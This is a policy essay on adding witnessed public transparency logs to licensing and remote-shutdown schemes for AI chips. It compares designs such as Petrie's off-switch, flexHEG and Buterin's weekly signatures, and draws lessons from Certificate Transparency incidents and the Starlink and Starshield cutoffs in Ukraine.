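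Existing witnesses are not ready for this job. In April 2026, Transparency.dev listed only development and staging witnesses from the TrustFabric team, whose production witness was still in preparation. IPng Networks' *Certificate Transparency* page offers test and staging witnesses "as a courtesy". Geomys' *The Navigli Staging Witness* warns users to expect bugs in its witness, which runs in the same process as the company's own staging logs. A chip log would probably have to recruit its own witnesses, such as universities, courts or standards bodies.

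Witness signatures would also make the proofs much larger. The cosignature specification recommends a different type of signature for new deployments, because a future quantum computer could forge the current type. Each of the recommended signatures takes 2,420 bytes instead of 64. Seven of them would add about 17 kilobytes to a proof, compared with about 1 kilobyte for the proof's hashes in a log of 2 billion entries.

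### How the web's logs changed

Certificate Transparency has run at scale for over a decade, and its operators have replaced much of the original design. Under that 2013 design, a log operator that received a certificate could return a signed promise to add it within a set time, usually 24 hours, instead of adding it to the log at once. Aas (2025), in *End of Life Plan for RFC 6962 Certificate Transparency Logs*, says that important logs have broken this promise several times. Aas works at Let's Encrypt, which issues free web certificates and runs logs. A day's delay would be worse for chips than for certificates, since chips could stand idle for a whole day before anyone could read the order that stopped them.

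The old logs were also expensive. Let's Encrypt kept the entries in databases of 7 to 10 terabytes each and paid nearly seven figures a year for cloud services. Readers who tried to download a whole log could overload it. When operators limited the download speed to prevent this, readers took longer to find bad certificates.

*The Sunlight CT log* (Valsorda, 2023) proposes a cheaper design. The operator stores the tree as ordinary files, called tiles, each with 256 hashes or entries. Any web server can deliver a tile, anyone can keep a copy, and readers use the tiles to assemble proofs that a database would otherwise compute. The operator also makes each submitter wait until the entry is in the tree, so nobody has to rely on a promise to add it later. Valsorda estimated the cost at 2 to 10% of the old design's.

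Browsers and operators adopted tiled logs quickly. Google's *Chrome CT Policy changes to accept static-ct-api logs* allows them a delay of at most one minute. By November 2025, Chrome had accepted tiled logs from three operators, and DeBlasio (2025) proposed in *Discussion*, on behalf of the Chrome team, to stop requiring that every certificate also appear in an old-style log. Let's Encrypt's *Certificate Transparency (CT) Logs* page now lists only tiled logs. But MerkleMap, a service that searches the logs, argues in *Static Certificate Transparency* that Let's Encrypt overstated its costs and that a well-run database of that size should cost no more than $200,000 a year.

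A chip log could be much smaller than the web's. Transparency.dev's *Releases* notes for its log software imply that the world issues roughly 250 web certificates a second. One entry per day for each of a million chips would be about 12 a second, so the cost would be modest on either side's figures. But recording every license in Petrie's off-switch design would mean about 23,000 entries a second, roughly 90 times the web's rate. Such a log would be hard to read and might also be hard to write, since Valsorda claimed that his design could handle 30 times the 2023 rate.

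### One operator, several logs or a blockchain

In the newest designs, the body that writes the entries often runs the log as well. Valsorda's example is the checksum database for the Go programming language, which Google both writes and hosts. It records a hash of every published software module so that Google cannot later serve a different version to one user. With enough witnesses, the issuer of chip licenses could likewise host the log of its own actions, because it could not rewrite the log without being caught.

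The issuer should not host the only log, though, because witnesses do not notice what a host leaves out. It could refuse to accept operator C's license requests, and the log would still grow correctly. With three logs in three countries, C would need only one to accept its request. Web certificates are already spread across logs in this way. Browser makers often require promises from two or more logs per certificate, according to a draft on the next generation of certificates from the IETF, the body that writes internet standards.

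Several logs cost more to run than one, readers have to follow all of them, and someone has to police them. On the web, Google does much of the policing. *How Chrome Monitors CT Logs* (Acer, 2025) describes software that checks each log for availability, missing certificates and inconsistent trees, and engineers who aim to respond to incidents within 24 hours. Chip logs would need a similar body with the power to drop misbehaving logs.

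A public blockchain such as Bitcoin could also show everyone the same record, since thousands of independent computers hold copies and no single operator can alter them. Bitcoin handles only a handful of transactions a second, too few to record every entry, so the log's operator could write just the tree head to it every hour or so. New blocks arrive about every ten minutes and cautious users wait for six, so a tree head would take around an hour to settle. Readers would also have to check that the operator had not written two conflicting heads in different places. An offline chip would struggle to do that, whereas it could check seven witness signatures by itself.

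| | Cost | Delay | Resistance to coercion | If the operator is shut down |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One log, no witnesses | Lowest | Seconds | One order to the operator is enough | Entries survive only if readers kept copies |
| One log, 7 of 10 witnesses | Slightly higher | Seconds | Faking the log takes four witnesses, but the operator can still refuse entries | Witnesses keep the last tree head, and entries depend on copies |
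| Several logs with witnesses | Multiplied by the number of logs | That of the slowest required log | A government must also pressure every log to keep an entry out | The other logs continue |
| One log, tree heads on a blockchain | One log plus transaction fees | About an hour | Very hard to erase a tree head, but the operator can still refuse entries | Tree heads survive, and entries depend on copies |

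The best choice is probably two or three tiled logs in different countries with a shared set of witnesses. Writing a tree head to a blockchain once a day would cost little and would leave a trace even if a government took control of four witnesses.

Copies of the entries matter as much as the tree heads, because a reader can use a tree head to check that a copy is genuine but not to recover a lost entry. The copy can come from anyone, since the reader can recompute the top hash from it and compare the result with the witnessed one. At 200 megabytes a day, a year of entries would take up 73 gigabytes, which fits on a laptop. The cosignature specification allows witnesses to certify that they hold a full copy, and a designer could require several of them to do so.

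Readers would also notice if a log disappeared. In January 2026, according to the mailing-list thread *Sunsetting Tuscolo2025h2*, an operator took an expired certificate log offline before browsers had marked it as retired. The automated readers raised so many alarms that the operator put it back online.

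## Making chips depend on the log

Even a flawless log would not help operator C if the agency did not log its order. A chip could solve this problem by rejecting unlogged licenses and commands, as browsers reject unlogged certificates. Three proposals contain large parts of such a design.

### From request to running chip

Suppose one of operator C's chips has nearly used up its license. The steps below combine the request and license from Petrie's off-switch with a witnessed log.

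1. The chip generates a 128-bit random number, which engineers call a nonce. C submits the number to the log as a license request.
2. The issuer signs a license containing that number, the amount of work the chip may do and its maximum speed. It sends the license to the log instead of to C.
3. The log's operator adds the license as a new entry and signs a tree head that covers it. The witnesses countersign the tree head.
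4. C downloads the license, its inclusion proof and the countersigned tree head, and loads all three onto the chip.
5. The chip checks that the license contains the right number and carries the issuer's signature. It then checks the inclusion proof against the tree head.
6. The chip counts the valid witness signatures. If there are at least seven, it adds the new allowance and discards the random number.

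The random number prevents license reuse. Petrie estimates a chance of about 1 in 10²⁵ that a new number matches one from 36 trillion earlier licenses. The number also lets the chip reject an old tree head without having a clock. Nobody could have logged a license containing that number before the chip generated it, so any tree head that covers the license must be newer than the request.

The chip could apply the same rule to direct commands, such as an order to drop to half speed, and ignore any that came without an inclusion proof. Each command would also need an expiry date or a fresh random number. Otherwise the agency could reuse an old throttling order, which would still be in the log with a valid proof.

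Petrie notes that a whole chip's random numbers take up about 10 kilobytes, and that sending them out may worry operators of isolated data centers, because an insider could disguise stolen data as random numbers. A public log would make this worse, because the thief could read the data from the log. At two requests a day, 100,000 chips would publish 2 gigabytes of apparently random data daily. The chip could instead send out a hash of its numbers, which has far less room for hidden data, and the issuer could put that hash in the license.

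### Where the check should sit

Each of Petrie's security blocks needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, most of them for checking a signature. A compact hashing circuit is about the same size, so a block that also checked inclusion proofs might need twice as many. Ten thousand such blocks would use about 1% of the 80 billion transistors in an H100. Checking seven witness signatures in every block would be much harder, especially if they were the long signatures that resist quantum computers. It would be easier to check them once per chip, in one of the small general-purpose processors that Nvidia already builds into its chips, and have the blocks rely on the result.

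One check per chip would protect Operator C, which wants its chips to ignore unlogged orders and so has no reason to tamper. The favored operator does have a reason, because with secret licenses it could run more chips than the log shows, and the agency would not object. It might be able to break a single check. In *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Petrie and Aarne describe a common attack on firmware, in which someone disturbs the chip's voltage at the exact moment it checks a signature, so that a false signature passes.

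### What the nearest chip designs leave out

Petrie designed the off-switch to stop people from using chips without permission. His main adversary is a hidden project with perhaps a billion dollars, and his most ambitious aim is to withstand a state that physically holds the chips. He also wants to prevent anyone from using the blocks to stop legitimate work. But he doesn't treat the license issuer as an adversary or cover how it decides on licenses, and his chips would accept a license that no third party had seen.

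Petrie mentions a log as future work. The blocks could together produce a "tamper-resistant, distributed audit log", in which each block attests to the computations it has allowed. This log would record how owners use their chips but not what the issuer does to them, though an operator could use it to prove when its chips stopped. It would also weaken the design, because a block needs a private key to attest to anything. Petrie's main block stores only a public key, so an attacker who scans the chip finds no secret worth stealing.

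Petrie and colleagues pay more attention to the issuer in their sealed-case design, flexHEG (flexible hardware-enabled guarantee). They want authorities to be able to prove which licenses those authorities have and have not issued. A license itself proves that the issuer signed it. Proving that the issuer never signed one is harder, and Petrie and Aarne expect it to require evidence from every device that holds the signing key. If chips accepted only published licenses, that proof would hardly matter, because a license missing from the log could not have let a chip run, whoever had signed it.

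The flexHEG update process has the same gap. In the code that *Technical Options* includes for accepting new rules, the processor hashes the new firmware, skips unknown and duplicate signers, and accepts the update once enough of the remaining signatures are valid. Licenses can set a minimum firmware version, so a chip with outdated rules stops. The processor never checks whether anyone outside the group of signers has seen the update.

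*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* describes how a state could secretly evade stricter rules. Suppose several states agree on such rules, but one state's signature is enough to extend the old ones. A state could sign the new rules in public and secretly extend the old rules for some of its own data centers. Chips running on the extension could not detect that newer rules existed.

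The report offers three remedies. States could require more signatures for an extension, but then a few of them could block extensions for everyone's chips by refusing to sign. Chips could report which firmware they run, but a state could claim that the chips in its secret data center had been lost in transit. Finally, each state could keep its key in a device that numbers everything it signs. The report leaves this last option for further research.

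Requiring proof of publication would be a simpler remedy, because an extension would then work only if the other states could see it. It would also strengthen the numbering scheme, since a missing number would reveal an unpublished signature. Chips could look for newer rules themselves. An inclusion proof cannot show that a log contains nothing newer, but a log of only rule changes might gain a dozen entries a year, so a chip could read the whole list, recompute the top hash and refuse the old rules if it found newer ones. The chip would need a clock to check the dates on the witness signatures, because otherwise its owner could keep showing it an old list.

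### One permission for every chip

In *d/acc* (Buterin, 2025), Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin suggests fitting industrial AI hardware, but not consumer devices, with a trusted chip that lets it run only if three major international bodies all sign every week. At least one of the bodies should have no military ties. The same signatures would license every device, so the bodies could not single anyone out. He adds that the hardware could optionally require a zero-knowledge proof that the bodies had published the signatures on a blockchain. Such a proof shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else, and it can be short enough that the chip never has to read the blockchain.

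Buterin wants the ability to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99% for a year or two if AI becomes dangerous. He would turn to this only if legal liability proved too weak, and he considers both measures temporary.

His scheme depends on publication, though he treats it as optional. He argues that nobody could practically authorize one device without authorizing all the others, but that is true only if everyone can get the signatures. The three bodies could sign as usual and send the signatures only to the favored operator. The signatures would work on all 500,000 chips in the five-operator example, but the other four operators would not have them. If chips required proof of publication, the signatures would have to be somewhere that anyone could copy them.

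With both features, the group behind the seizure could not stop one operator without stopping them all. Any one of the three bodies could still halt all the chips by refusing to sign, but everyone would notice. If the bodies published their signatures separately, everyone could also see which signature was missing. The log would also be small, with three signatures a week instead of billions of licenses a day.

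The issuer could not use this scheme to stop a smuggled chip, because the signatures that let every lawful chip run would let that one run too. American legislators would probably reject the scheme for that reason. Buterin might not mind, since he would rather limit everyone equally and criticizes export controls because they depend on trusting one side and not the other.

A shared signature also cannot contain each chip's own random number, and Buterin does not describe another way to prevent reuse. The bodies could number the weeks, and each chip could accept only a higher number than the last. But an owner who kept a spare chip in storage for 20 weeks could save those weeks' signatures and use them to run the chip for 20 weeks after the bodies stopped signing. A tamper-proof clock in each chip would prevent this.

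| | Petrie's off-switch | FlexHEG | Buterin's weekly signatures |
|---|---|---|---|
| What one permission covers | One block on one chip | One chip for a license, every chip for a rule update | Every industrial AI chip |
| When it ends | After a set amount of work, or at power-off | After a set time or number of cycles | After a week |
| Protection against reuse | Random number | Version numbers for updates | Not specified |
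| Proof of publication | None | None | Optional |
| If nothing arrives | Chip stops | Chip stops or drops to a basic set of permitted uses | Chip stops |

### A promise to publish or proof of publication

Chips could accept a log's signed promise to add the license later instead of requiring an inclusion proof, as browsers did under the original Certificate Transparency design. With the usual 24-hour deadline for adding entries, a favored chip operator could use up each one-day license before anyone could read it. If the log's operator broke its promise, the chip would already have done the work.

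The problem is worse for software. *Contour* (2017), a design for public logs of software updates, explains why detecting bad updates afterward, as Certificate Transparency does with certificates, does not work well. An attacker who controls a device's network connection can show it a false version of the log, and a bad update may contain code that stops the device from comparing its version with anyone else's. By the deadline for the log to keep its promise, the device may no longer be able to check whether it did.

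Chips have no reason to accept a promise that a command will be logged, because waiting for proof that it has been logged causes little delay. Witnesses can countersign within seconds, and an owner can request a license days before needing it. Even an emergency order to stop would be delayed by only a minute or so.

However, a license can be in the tree without being public. A log's operator could add the license, collect the witness signatures and then refuse to show anyone the entry. The witnesses would not notice, because they never need to see entries. This would again allow the trick of sending Buterin's signatures to one operator. Chips could guard against it by requiring some signatures from witnesses that certify they hold a full copy of the log. The 7 of 10 rule tolerates up to three dishonest witnesses, so four such signatures would guarantee that at least one honest witness had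 the entry and could release it.

### When no license arrives

A chip can reject a license that nobody published, but this check doesn't help when the issuer withholds a license, because the chip receives nothing to check. All three designs normally stop a chip when permission fails to arrive, a policy known as default-stop. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) presents this as the main benefit of licensing, a "pause button" that works even on chips already installed. The issuer could use it, for example, when a chip moves to a forbidden country or when new export controls come into force. But the issuer could also shut chips down covertly, since withholding a license creates no log entry. *International Security Applications* describes a state that gets around the restrictions on its own chips, then disables its rivals' chips by refusing to sign anyone else's updates.

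Under the opposite policy, default-run, a chip keeps working until it receives a published revocation. An issuer that wanted to stop the chip would have to put its order in the log. Since an owner can block a revocation, designers would need to limit how long a chip can run without receiving any outside message.

Suppose licenses last 7 days, and a chip with an expired license keeps running at full speed for a 30-day grace period unless it receives a published revocation. The agency renews two operators' licenses and then stops answering their requests. Under default-stop, their 200,000 chips would be idle by day 7. With the grace period, the chips would run until day 37, giving the operators another 6 million chip-days of computing (200,000 × 30) and a month to go to court or to the newspapers while still serving their customers. To stop the chips sooner, the agency would have to publish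 a revocation.

Suppose the agency is honest and learns that an operator with 100,000 chips is training a model that could help people make biological weapons. A cooperative operator would stop within minutes under either policy, but a hostile one would unplug the cable and keep training until its chips stopped themselves. If each chip does about 10¹⁵ operations a second, roughly the speed of an H100, and spends a third of its time on useful arithmetic, the cluster does about 2.9 × 10²⁴ operations a day.

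| | 7-day license, then stop | 7-day license, then 30-day grace period |
|---|---|---|
| Issuer silently refuses to renew | Chips stop by day 7 | Chips stop by day 37, or earlier if the issuer publishes a revocation |
| Emergency, owner cooperates | Minutes | Minutes |
| Emergency, owner unplugs the cable | By day 7 | By day 37 |
| Work a hostile owner could still do | About 2 × 10²⁵ operations | About 1.1 × 10²⁶ operations |

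*Technical Options* gives 10²⁶ operations as an example cap on a single workload. Under default-stop, the hostile operator would reach a fifth of that cap before its chips stopped. With the grace period, it would finish the run. Halving the chips' speed during the grace period would cut the total to about 6 × 10²⁵, but it would leave the victims of a covert shutdown at half speed for a month.

### A better grace period

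Before starting the 30-day grace period, the chip could require an inclusion proof for its own license request. An operator whose request the agency ignored would then have to publish that request to keep its chips running, which would leave a public record that the agency hadn't answered.

The chip would also have to record that it had used its grace period, or its owner could restart it and claim another 30 days. Petrie's main design keeps no such record, since its allowance returns to zero at power-off. He sketches a variant that records each license by permanently altering a component called an antifuse, but notes that this requires a high voltage from outside the block, which an attacker might be able to cut off.

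The emergency stop needs a different fix. The issuer could put revocations in a small separate log, and a chip in its grace period could require the complete list every day, with a tree head less than 24 hours old. The owner could not leave out a revocation, because the top hash would no longer match, and a disconnected chip would stop once it lacked a current list. A hostile operator would then get at most the 7 days left on its license, while the victims of a silent refusal would still get 37 days. Isolated data centers could receive the list through a one-way link that lets no data out, which Petrie and Aarne suggest for delivering licenses.

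This looks like the best option, though it needs a trustworthy clock. Petrie and Aarne list accurate timekeeping among their requirements for the flexHEG processor, but Petrie's security blocks count operations and have no clock.

### When the log is down

If chips need proof from the log, an attacker can stop them by taking the log offline. Petrie's precautions against a broken connection to the issuer would work here too. Licenses would last for days, with satellite links or hand-delivered drives as a backup. If owners renewed their 7-day licenses halfway through, a three-day outage would affect nobody. A chip in its grace period would be more vulnerable. It could not tell an outage from an unplugged cable, so it would have to stop in both cases.

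Several logs would help, but the chip would have to treat licenses and revocations differently. It could accept a license that appeared in any one of three logs. If it checked only one log for revocations, an owner would show the chip a log that lacked the revocation. The system could require the issuer to publish each revocation in two of the three logs, and the chip to check current lists from two. Any two logs would include at least one that listed the revocation, so the chip would see it, and one log could fail without stopping the issuer or the owner.

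For a longer outage, chips could accept unlogged licenses that last 24 hours, but no more than three in a row. Without that limit, an agency could shut the logs down and secretly license its friends for as long as it kept the logs down. Baker and colleagues worry that an attacker might similarly sabotage the chips that approve licenses in their scheme, and suggest keeping backups in highly secure locations. Witnesses could store spare signing devices the same way.

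### Stolen keys

A thief with the issuer's private key could sign unlimited licenses, and in the designs as published, the issuer might never find out. If chips required proof that a license had been logged, the thief would have to log each license before using it, and the issuer would find licenses in the log that it had not signed. Requiring several parties to sign each license would complement the log by making the theft harder.

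Discovering the theft would not stop the thief from using the key, because Petrie wires the matching public key permanently into the chip and the issuer could not replace it. Since chips would reject any license missing from the logs, the log operators could refuse to log a license signed with the stolen key unless the issuer had also signed it with a new one. But this would let the operators decide who gets a license. They should use this power only after a published entry has retired the key, and they should log every refusal.

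Default-run makes a stolen key more dangerous in one respect, because if chips obeyed published revocations, a thief could revoke all 500,000 at once. Under default-stop, a thief could keep chips running but not stop them. A 24-hour delay before revocations took effect would give the issuer time to cancel them, but it would also delay every genuine emergency stop by a day. Losing a key would be less serious, because the grace period would give the issuer a month to recover it from one of the encrypted backups that Petrie recommends keeping in several places.

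### Updates that remove the check

If the log check is part of the chip's firmware, the manufacturer could remove it with an update, perhaps on a government's orders. The chip should therefore refuse any firmware that lacks proof of publication. The code that enforces this has to be in memory that nobody can rewrite, or one bad update could disable the check on all later ones.

The chip would also need to refuse downgrades to older firmware. Log entries are never removed, so a version with a known security hole would still have a valid inclusion proof years later. Some devices already do this by accepting only firmware with a higher version number than the one stored in their secure memory.

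A logged update can still be harmful. The log would probably hold a hash of the firmware or the machine code itself, and few people could tell from either whether the new version ignores the witnesses. *Software Distribution Transparency and Auditability* (2017) describes an earlier system, CHAINIAC, in which some witnesses check that the software matches its published source code. To use this approach, chipmakers, who keep most of their source code secret, would have to publish at least the part that checks licenses.

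The list of witnesses raises the same issue. If the manufacturer wired ten witness keys into the chip, every chip would stop once four witnesses had closed down, because nobody could collect seven signatures. If the manufacturer could change the list, it could replace the witnesses with its own. CHAINIAC allows witness keys to change but relies on a master key that its owner keeps offline, which for chips would give control of the list to whoever held that key. It would be safer for chips to accept a new list only if seven of the current ten witnesses had signed it and the log contained it.

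### Chips without the check

Millions of AI chips already in use lack these features. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests that manufacturers might be able to add operating licenses to current chips through a firmware update, and they could add a log check in the same update. Owners would have to install the update, and they have no reason to unless a law requires it, because their chips already run without a license. Manufacturers could instead replace a part such as the network card, which is quicker than redesigning the chip, but an owner could disconnect a separate part more easily.

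New hardware would take years to replace the old. Petrie and Aarne allow 1 to 4 years to add the feature to all leading chip designs. Drawing on estimates from the research institute Epoch AI, they allow another 2.7 to 3.9 years for the previous generation to stop being useful for the most advanced AI, for a total of 3.7 to 7.9 years. In the meantime, Baker and colleagues would use satellite images and other non-technical means to track down older clusters.

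Old chips would make a general halt unfair. Suppose 30,000 of the favored operator's 100,000 chips are old ones that need no license, while every other operator has only new chips. If Buterin's three bodies stopped signing, 470,000 chips would stop and the favored operator would own every chip still running. The seizure would succeed even though all the signatures, and the refusal to sign, were public.

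The most worrying chips are those that need a license but do not check the log. If manufacturers add the off-switch in one generation and the log check in the next, every chip they sell in between will accept secret commands. In Petrie's design the key and the checking circuit are permanent, so nobody could fix those chips later, and they would stay in use at the frontier for about three years after their replacements arrived.

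## Checking the log against what happens to the chips

Chips that accept only logged commands will still carry out a logged command that the issuer had no right to give, and they cannot determine why a license never arrived. Only people can catch these abuses. A *monitor* is a party that reads a log's entries and looks for ones that should not be there. For remote hardware actions, monitors would have to check whether each entry was properly authorized and whether every real outage has an entry.

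### The two checks

The first check starts from the log. When the order halving the speed of operator C's chips appears, a monitor verifies the issuer's signature, looks up the statute and order number, and checks whether the named official had the power to approve it. The listed reason is "overdue compliance report", so the monitor asks C for its filing receipt and searches the log for operators that filed late but kept running at full speed. Software can flag a retired signing key or a missing second signature within seconds, but a person still has to check whether the report was overdue.

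In the second check, C records every hour how fast its chips ran and compares this with the speed that the logged licenses allow. If the chips ran slower, C looks for an ordinary cause such as heat, a power failure or a software bug. Any slowdown that remains unexplained could be the result of an unlogged action.

Web monitors mostly make the first check, because browsers already reject certificates that lack evidence of logging. The record of Certificate Transparency is therefore evidence about the first check only. The closest evidence about the second check comes from satellite terminals in Ukraine and trains in Poland that stopped working, though neither case had a log to consult.

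### Who would look

| Monitor | What it can see | What it might make up |
|---|---|---|
| Chip owner | Its own chips' speed, its license requests and the issuer's letters | Sabotage by the state, to excuse a missed deadline or a broken rule |
| Cloud customer | Slower jobs, a smaller quota and the provider's explanation | An excuse for a late product |
| Rival operator | The published license percentages of every large owner | Favoritism toward a competitor that simply bought more chips |
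| Journalist | What insiders say and the documents they leak | Probably nothing, but a source may invent a story |
| Foreign government | A full copy of the log, satellite images and intelligence | A seizure that never happened, to embarrass an adversary |

The chip owner has the best evidence of whether the log matches what happens to its chips, but it also takes the greatest risk by publishing it, because it will need the same issuer's signature next month. The owner's customers risk less, and they can sometimes spot a discrepancy. If a cloud provider blames the agency for a shortage while the log shows the provider's licenses at 100%, a customer can tell that either the provider or the agency is hiding something, but not which one.

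Accusations based on an entry are easy to test because anyone can look the entry up. If owners file license requests in the log themselves, they also can't easily claim that a request they never made was ignored. Accusations about an unlogged slowdown are harder to judge because they rest on the accuser's own measurements. Owners could file outage reports in the log as soon as they notice a problem, before they know who else has one. If four competitors reported the same drop in the same hour, few people would suspect collusion.

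### Symantec

Symantec, an American security company, was one of the largest certificate authorities of the 2010s. HTML Goodies' *Google Chrome to Distrust Symantec-Issued Web Certificates* (2017) recounts that in 2015 Google discovered Symantec had issued a certificate for google.com that Google had not requested. It was an "extended validation" certificate, a type for which authorities are supposed to check the buyer's identity with special care. Chrome had started requiring logging for that type earlier in the year, and Google found the certificate in the logs within days. iDrop News' *Google Reprimands Cybersecurity Firm Symantec* reports that Symantec fired some of its staff.

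This was about the easiest case for monitoring, because Google ran logs itself, knew which certificates it had requested and had engineers watching. In January 2017, an independent researcher found 108 more wrongly issued certificates. *Google plans to distrust all current Symantec certificates* (Böck, 2017) notes that several were for domains whose owners had not requested them. Those owners could have searched the same logs, but the alarm came from the researcher instead.

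The Chrome team opened an investigation on January 19 into 127 certificates, and eWeek reported that the total grew to at least 30,000, issued over several years. The team said that Symantec's answers to each set of Google's questions revealed a larger problem. Symantec had let outside organizations issue certificates in its name, and CIO Dive reported that it had not supervised them properly. No one could have learned this from the logs alone, because a certificate looks the same whether or not anybody checked the applicant. Google found about a hundred of the bad certificates through the logs and learned of the rest by questioning Symantec.

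Symantec told The Hacker News (2017) that the claim of 30,000 wrongly issued certificates was "exaggerated and misleading". It also said that every major authority had issued some certificates wrongly and that Google had singled it out. A chip agency caught by a monitor would probably make similar objections.

Google did not need Symantec's agreement to act. In *Chrome's Plan to Distrust Symantec Certificates* (2017), it set out a timetable for reducing and then removing trust in the company's certificates. The first removals came in a test version of Chrome in March 2018, two and a half years after the google.com certificate and 14 months after the researcher's report. By then Symantec had sold its certificate business to a competitor, DigiCert, as The SSL Store's *Official* (2017) noted.

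### Twelve certificates for 1.1.1.1

Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, runs a service at the address 1.1.1.1 that millions of devices use to turn website names into network addresses. Between February 2024 and August 2025, a Croatian certificate authority called Fina issued 12 certificates for that address without Cloudflare's permission. A thief with one of these certificates and its private key could have impersonated the service to any device that trusted Fina, if the thief could also intercept the traffic. Fina told iTnews that it had created the certificates for internal testing (*Cert authority issued multiple rogue TLS credentials for Cloudflare DNS*). Cloudflare found no evidence that anybody had misused them.

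All 12 unauthorized certificates for 1.1.1.1 were in the public logs, but more than 18 months passed before somebody posted about them on the forum Hacker News, on September 1, 2025. Cloudflare was unusually well placed to notice sooner, since it runs its own logs and a monitor that warns customers about suspicious certificates. Cloudflare's *Addressing the unauthorized issuance of multiple TLS certificates for 1.1.1.1* (2025) explains why it didn't. The monitor did not send alerts about certificates for numerical addresses. Even for ordinary names, Cloudflare had so many legitimate certificates that staff could not review every alert, and it had not filtered the alerts well enough. It had therefore left them switched off for some of its own domains.

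Two people reported the problem through Cloudflare's program for security researchers, but staff misjudged both reports. A message to a public mailing list on September 3 finally reached the right team, which replied after 34 minutes. Microsoft, whose software trusted Fina, began blocking the certificates that evening, and Fina had revoked them all by the next morning, a year and a half after the problem began.

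Luck also played a part. Most of the software that uses 1.1.1.1 accepts unlogged certificates, so Fina could have left its certificates out of the logs without affecting that software, and nobody would have found them there.

A large chip owner could easily repeat Cloudflare's mistake. If it received 100,000 routine license entries a day, it might soon stop reading them. The issuer should therefore publish refusals, throttles and revocations in a separate list. Normally, that list would be short enough for one person to read quickly.

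### Monitors that miss entries

Most website owners rely on services that download whole logs and let them search the results. If a service returns an incomplete list of an owner's certificates, the owner may never see a fraudulent one. Li, Lin and colleagues examined how reliable these services are in *Certificate Transparency in the Wild* (2019) and again in *The Invisible Side of Certificate Transparency* (2021). Kimura (2023), in *Reliability of Monitors*, quoted their finding that services "frequently fail to return a complete set" and asked a forum on Certificate Transparency policy whether anybody had a remedy. He had found surprisingly little written about the problem.

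A later study, *Certificate Transparency Revisited*, points out that nothing in the system forces these services to behave correctly. It presents a tool that asks several services about the same domain and looks for the cause when their answers differ. A 52-day run on 8.26 million certificates from about 6,000 domains revealed 14 likely design or programming faults in six services.

A chip log should be easier to monitor because it would be small enough for every large owner to keep a full copy instead of relying on a search service. The owner's software could still misread an entry, so it would be sensible to run two programs written by different people and compare their results.

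### The power to distrust

The web's monitors would matter much less if nobody could act on what they found. A certificate is useful only if browsers accept it, and a few companies, including Google, Apple, Microsoft and Mozilla, each keep their own list of trusted authorities. Any of them can drop an authority without going to court. Their users only have to install an update, and website owners can switch to another authority. According to Cloudflare, Chrome and Mozilla did this to Entrust, another large authority, by refusing certificates it issued after November 2024. The lists also limit damage in advance. Chrome, Apple and Mozilla had never trusted Fina by default, so its mistake didn't put their users at risk.

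AI chips have no equivalent. Nobody can replace a key that is wired into the chip, and if the key is in the firmware, a government that was abusing the agency could probably stop the manufacturer from replacing it. If there is only one issuer, distrusting it would either stop every chip for lack of a license, which punishes the victims, or let every chip run without one, which ends the controls.

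With several issuers, it would be practical to stop trusting one. Suppose five states each hold a key and a chip needs valid signatures from any three. If monitors caught one state abusing its key, the other four could remove it and the chips would keep running. The chips would need a list of issuers that the states could change, protected in the same way as the list of witnesses so that no state could rewrite it alone. Even then, three or four governments would have to agree to act against another, perhaps an ally, whereas Google could drop Symantec on its own authority.

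### Starlink, 2022

Satellite terminals, like AI chips that accept remote commands, are expensive machines that a distant company can switch off, and armies depend on them. In late September 2022, Ukrainian troops advancing near the city of Kherson lost their connection to Starlink, the satellite internet service of Elon Musk's company SpaceX. Surveillance drones went dark and artillery units struggled to aim. Officials made panicked calls to the Pentagon and learned little. Those who lost service could not tell whether the cause was a technical fault or sabotage. They had reason to suspect sabotage, since Western officials had blamed Russia for a cyberattack on another satellite operator earlier in the war.

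In July 2025, Reuters (2025) reported that Musk had ordered the cutoff. Three people familiar with the command said that SpaceX staff had switched off at least a hundred terminals. The press had reported an outage within days, but the alleged order became public only 34 months later, when insiders talked to reporters.

Much of the story is still in dispute. SpaceX called the report inaccurate but did not identify an error, and Musk had written a few months earlier that "We would never do such a thing." One of the three sources dated the order to September 30, and the other two could only place it around then. A signals specialist remembered an outage of several hours, while a drone expert elsewhere in the south remembered several days. Reuters could not establish what prompted the order.

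Musk's biographer, Walter Isaacson, had earlier written that Musk ordered Starlink to disable coverage in Crimea in the same month. Musk replied that Crimea had never had coverage and that he had refused a Ukrainian request to provide it. Isaacson conceded that his account was flawed. A log that recorded requests as well as shutdowns could have shown which version was right.

### Starshield, 2026

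In October 2026, Ukraine lost service again, this time on Starshield, SpaceX's version of Starlink for governments. The terminals stopped working on fast-moving drones, including those that shoot down Russian drones. Ukrainian officials noticed within about a day and announced it, but could not find out who had given the order.

Accounts conflict over who limited Ukraine's access to SpaceX's satellite network. Musk said that the US military, and ultimately the president, decided any limits. *Order to limit Starshield for Ukraine came from inside White House* (The Straits Times) reports that officials told Reuters the same about the order's origin, while a senior US official denied that the president had made such a request. CBS News' *Musk chose to restrict Ukraine's access to SpaceX satellite network, sources say* later attributed the decision to Musk, as did a Wall Street Journal report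 that Reuters could not verify (Shah 2026, *Musk ordered slowdown of Starlink service used by Ukraine’s military, WSJ reports*). Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth pointed to SpaceX's terms of service, and Trump said he would like to find out who was responsible. According to Babel's *AP*, the White House also spoke of a "technical malfunction", and the Pentagon's inspector general declined to take up the question and suggested the Air Force instead.

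Ukraine's service returned to its earlier speed on October 24. On November 13, senior senators wrote to Musk demanding that SpaceX preserve its records. They asked for the dates of each restriction, the authority for it, the configuration changes and the names of the people who authorized them (Senate Foreign Relations Committee, 2026). An entry in a chip log would need almost the same fields. The senators were asking the company whose conduct was in question for this information a month after the event.

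By then, the problem had returned. Ukraine's defense ministry recorded a cutoff at 161 kilometers an hour over Russian-occupied territory and none over Ukrainian-held territory, according to The Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine seeks explanation on Starshield speed restrictions from US*. SpaceX replied, "There has been no change." UNN's *SpaceX denied changes following reports of a new Starshield outage for Ukraine* (2026) quotes a Ukrainian official as saying that 10% of missions failed on the first day, 50% on the second and 100% on the third. A diplomat told reporters that daily tests in several areas had given the same result for five days, according to UNIAN's *Democrats in Congress are threatening to cut off funding for SpaceX*.

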